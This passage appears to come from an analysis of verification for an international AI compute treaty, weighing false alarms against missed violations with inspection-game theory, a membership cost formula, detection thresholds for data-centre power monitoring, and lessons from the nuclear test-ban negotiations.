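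If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would cheat, every accusation would be false, and governments that understood this would ignore them all. Cheating would then become worthwhile again. Game theorists avoid this circular problem by letting the inspector move first, which they call inspector leadership. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir explain it in a 2002 survey of inspection games. The inspector announces its test and commits to act on the result, so the inspected party finds it best to comply. The inspector must still carry out its threat when an alarm sounds, even though the alarm is probably false.

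A treaty could fix the consequences of failed tests in advance. For instance, a state that failed three tests might lose access to imported chips until a joint inspection cleared it, without any vote on whether the other parties believed the charge. The penalty would keep its force, but compliant states would sometimes suffer it because of false alarms.

### Whether membership is worth the trouble

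A state also has to want to stay. Suppose membership is worth v a year to a compliant state, because the treaty restrains its rivals. The state answers q unfounded inquiries a year at a cost of k each, and its chance of a false accusation in a year is A. Membership pays if

v ≥ q × k + A × b

Suppose a government has 500 of the 1,000 data centers and receives 60 unfounded inquiries a year. Let v be 0.5, half the gain from one successful violation, and let each inquiry cause a loss of 0.005, or 0.3 a year in total. With three independent tests and fixed penalties, the chance of a false accusation is 0.6% a year, which adds only 0.02 to the expected loss. The total of 0.32 is less than v, so the government stays in the treaty. If a shared fault raises the chance of a false accusation to 6.5%, accusations add 0.26 instead. The total of 0.56 is more than v, so the government is better off leaving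 even though it has kept every rule.

If the other parties discounted accusations instead, b would fall to about 1.4 and the loss from the accusations would be only 0.09. The government would stay in the treaty, but the treaty would be weaker against cheats. Raising the penalty involves the same conflict, because doubling b from 4 to 8 lowers the detection chance needed from 20% to 11% but doubles the loss from every false accusation.

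The values of v and k are invented, and a real government would struggle to state its own, but the formula can still be used to find savings. In the example with independent tests, the inquiries cost more than ten times as much as the accusations. If analysts used data they already held to clear half of the flags, the government would save 0.15 a year, more than it could gain from making the third test perfect.

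The test-ban talks fit this pattern. To the Soviet leadership, the burden k of a single inspection was very high even if it found nothing. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country's position was. The minimum number of inspections the Americans thought necessary for deterrence was higher than the maximum the Soviets would accept. The gap was small, since according to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The clarification procedures described in the last section serve partly to lower k.

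### The case for more alarms

There is a serious argument on the other side. If one missed violation could be catastrophic, a treaty body should accept a great many false alarms to avoid it. Decision theory makes this precise. The body should flag a site when the reading is more likely under a violation than under compliance by a factor of at least

(chance of compliance / chance of violation) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

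Suppose that in one site-month out of 10,000, a site hides 6 megawatts on the power meter. The best threshold then depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Threshold above declared power | False flags in ten years | Chance of detecting 6 MW in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 3.0 MW | 8,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 MW | 28,000 | 99% |
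| 1 million | About zero | 62,000 | 99.9% |

Choosing the 1% rate in the reference example therefore means judging a missed violation to be about a thousand times as bad as a false flag. Someone who fears that a secret training run could produce a model able to do enormous harm would find that ratio far too low. This objection looks right for flags alone, because if each flag takes an analyst an hour, 28,000 flags in ten years would occupy fewer than two analysts.

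This argument is much weaker for accusations. The formula treats the harm from each false alarm as constant, but as false accusations accumulate, b falls and compliant states leave. A treaty body that lowers its standard for accusation to catch every violator may therefore deter fewer of them. It can act on weak evidence of a terrible violation without accusing anyone, for example by ordering an urgent re-run of the site's workloads.

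An imperfect treaty should also be compared with having no treaty, because a state that rejects one for missing too many violations still faces whatever its rivals do without it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, made this argument in the debate over inspections, saying that the risk to the United States was greater without a test ban than with one. Daley describes how the opposite reasoning can create a cycle in AI verification. Opponents cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The monitored state responds by restricting access, which leaves more uncertainty.

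In 1959 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, suggested that even 100 inspections a year would not be quite enough. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests.
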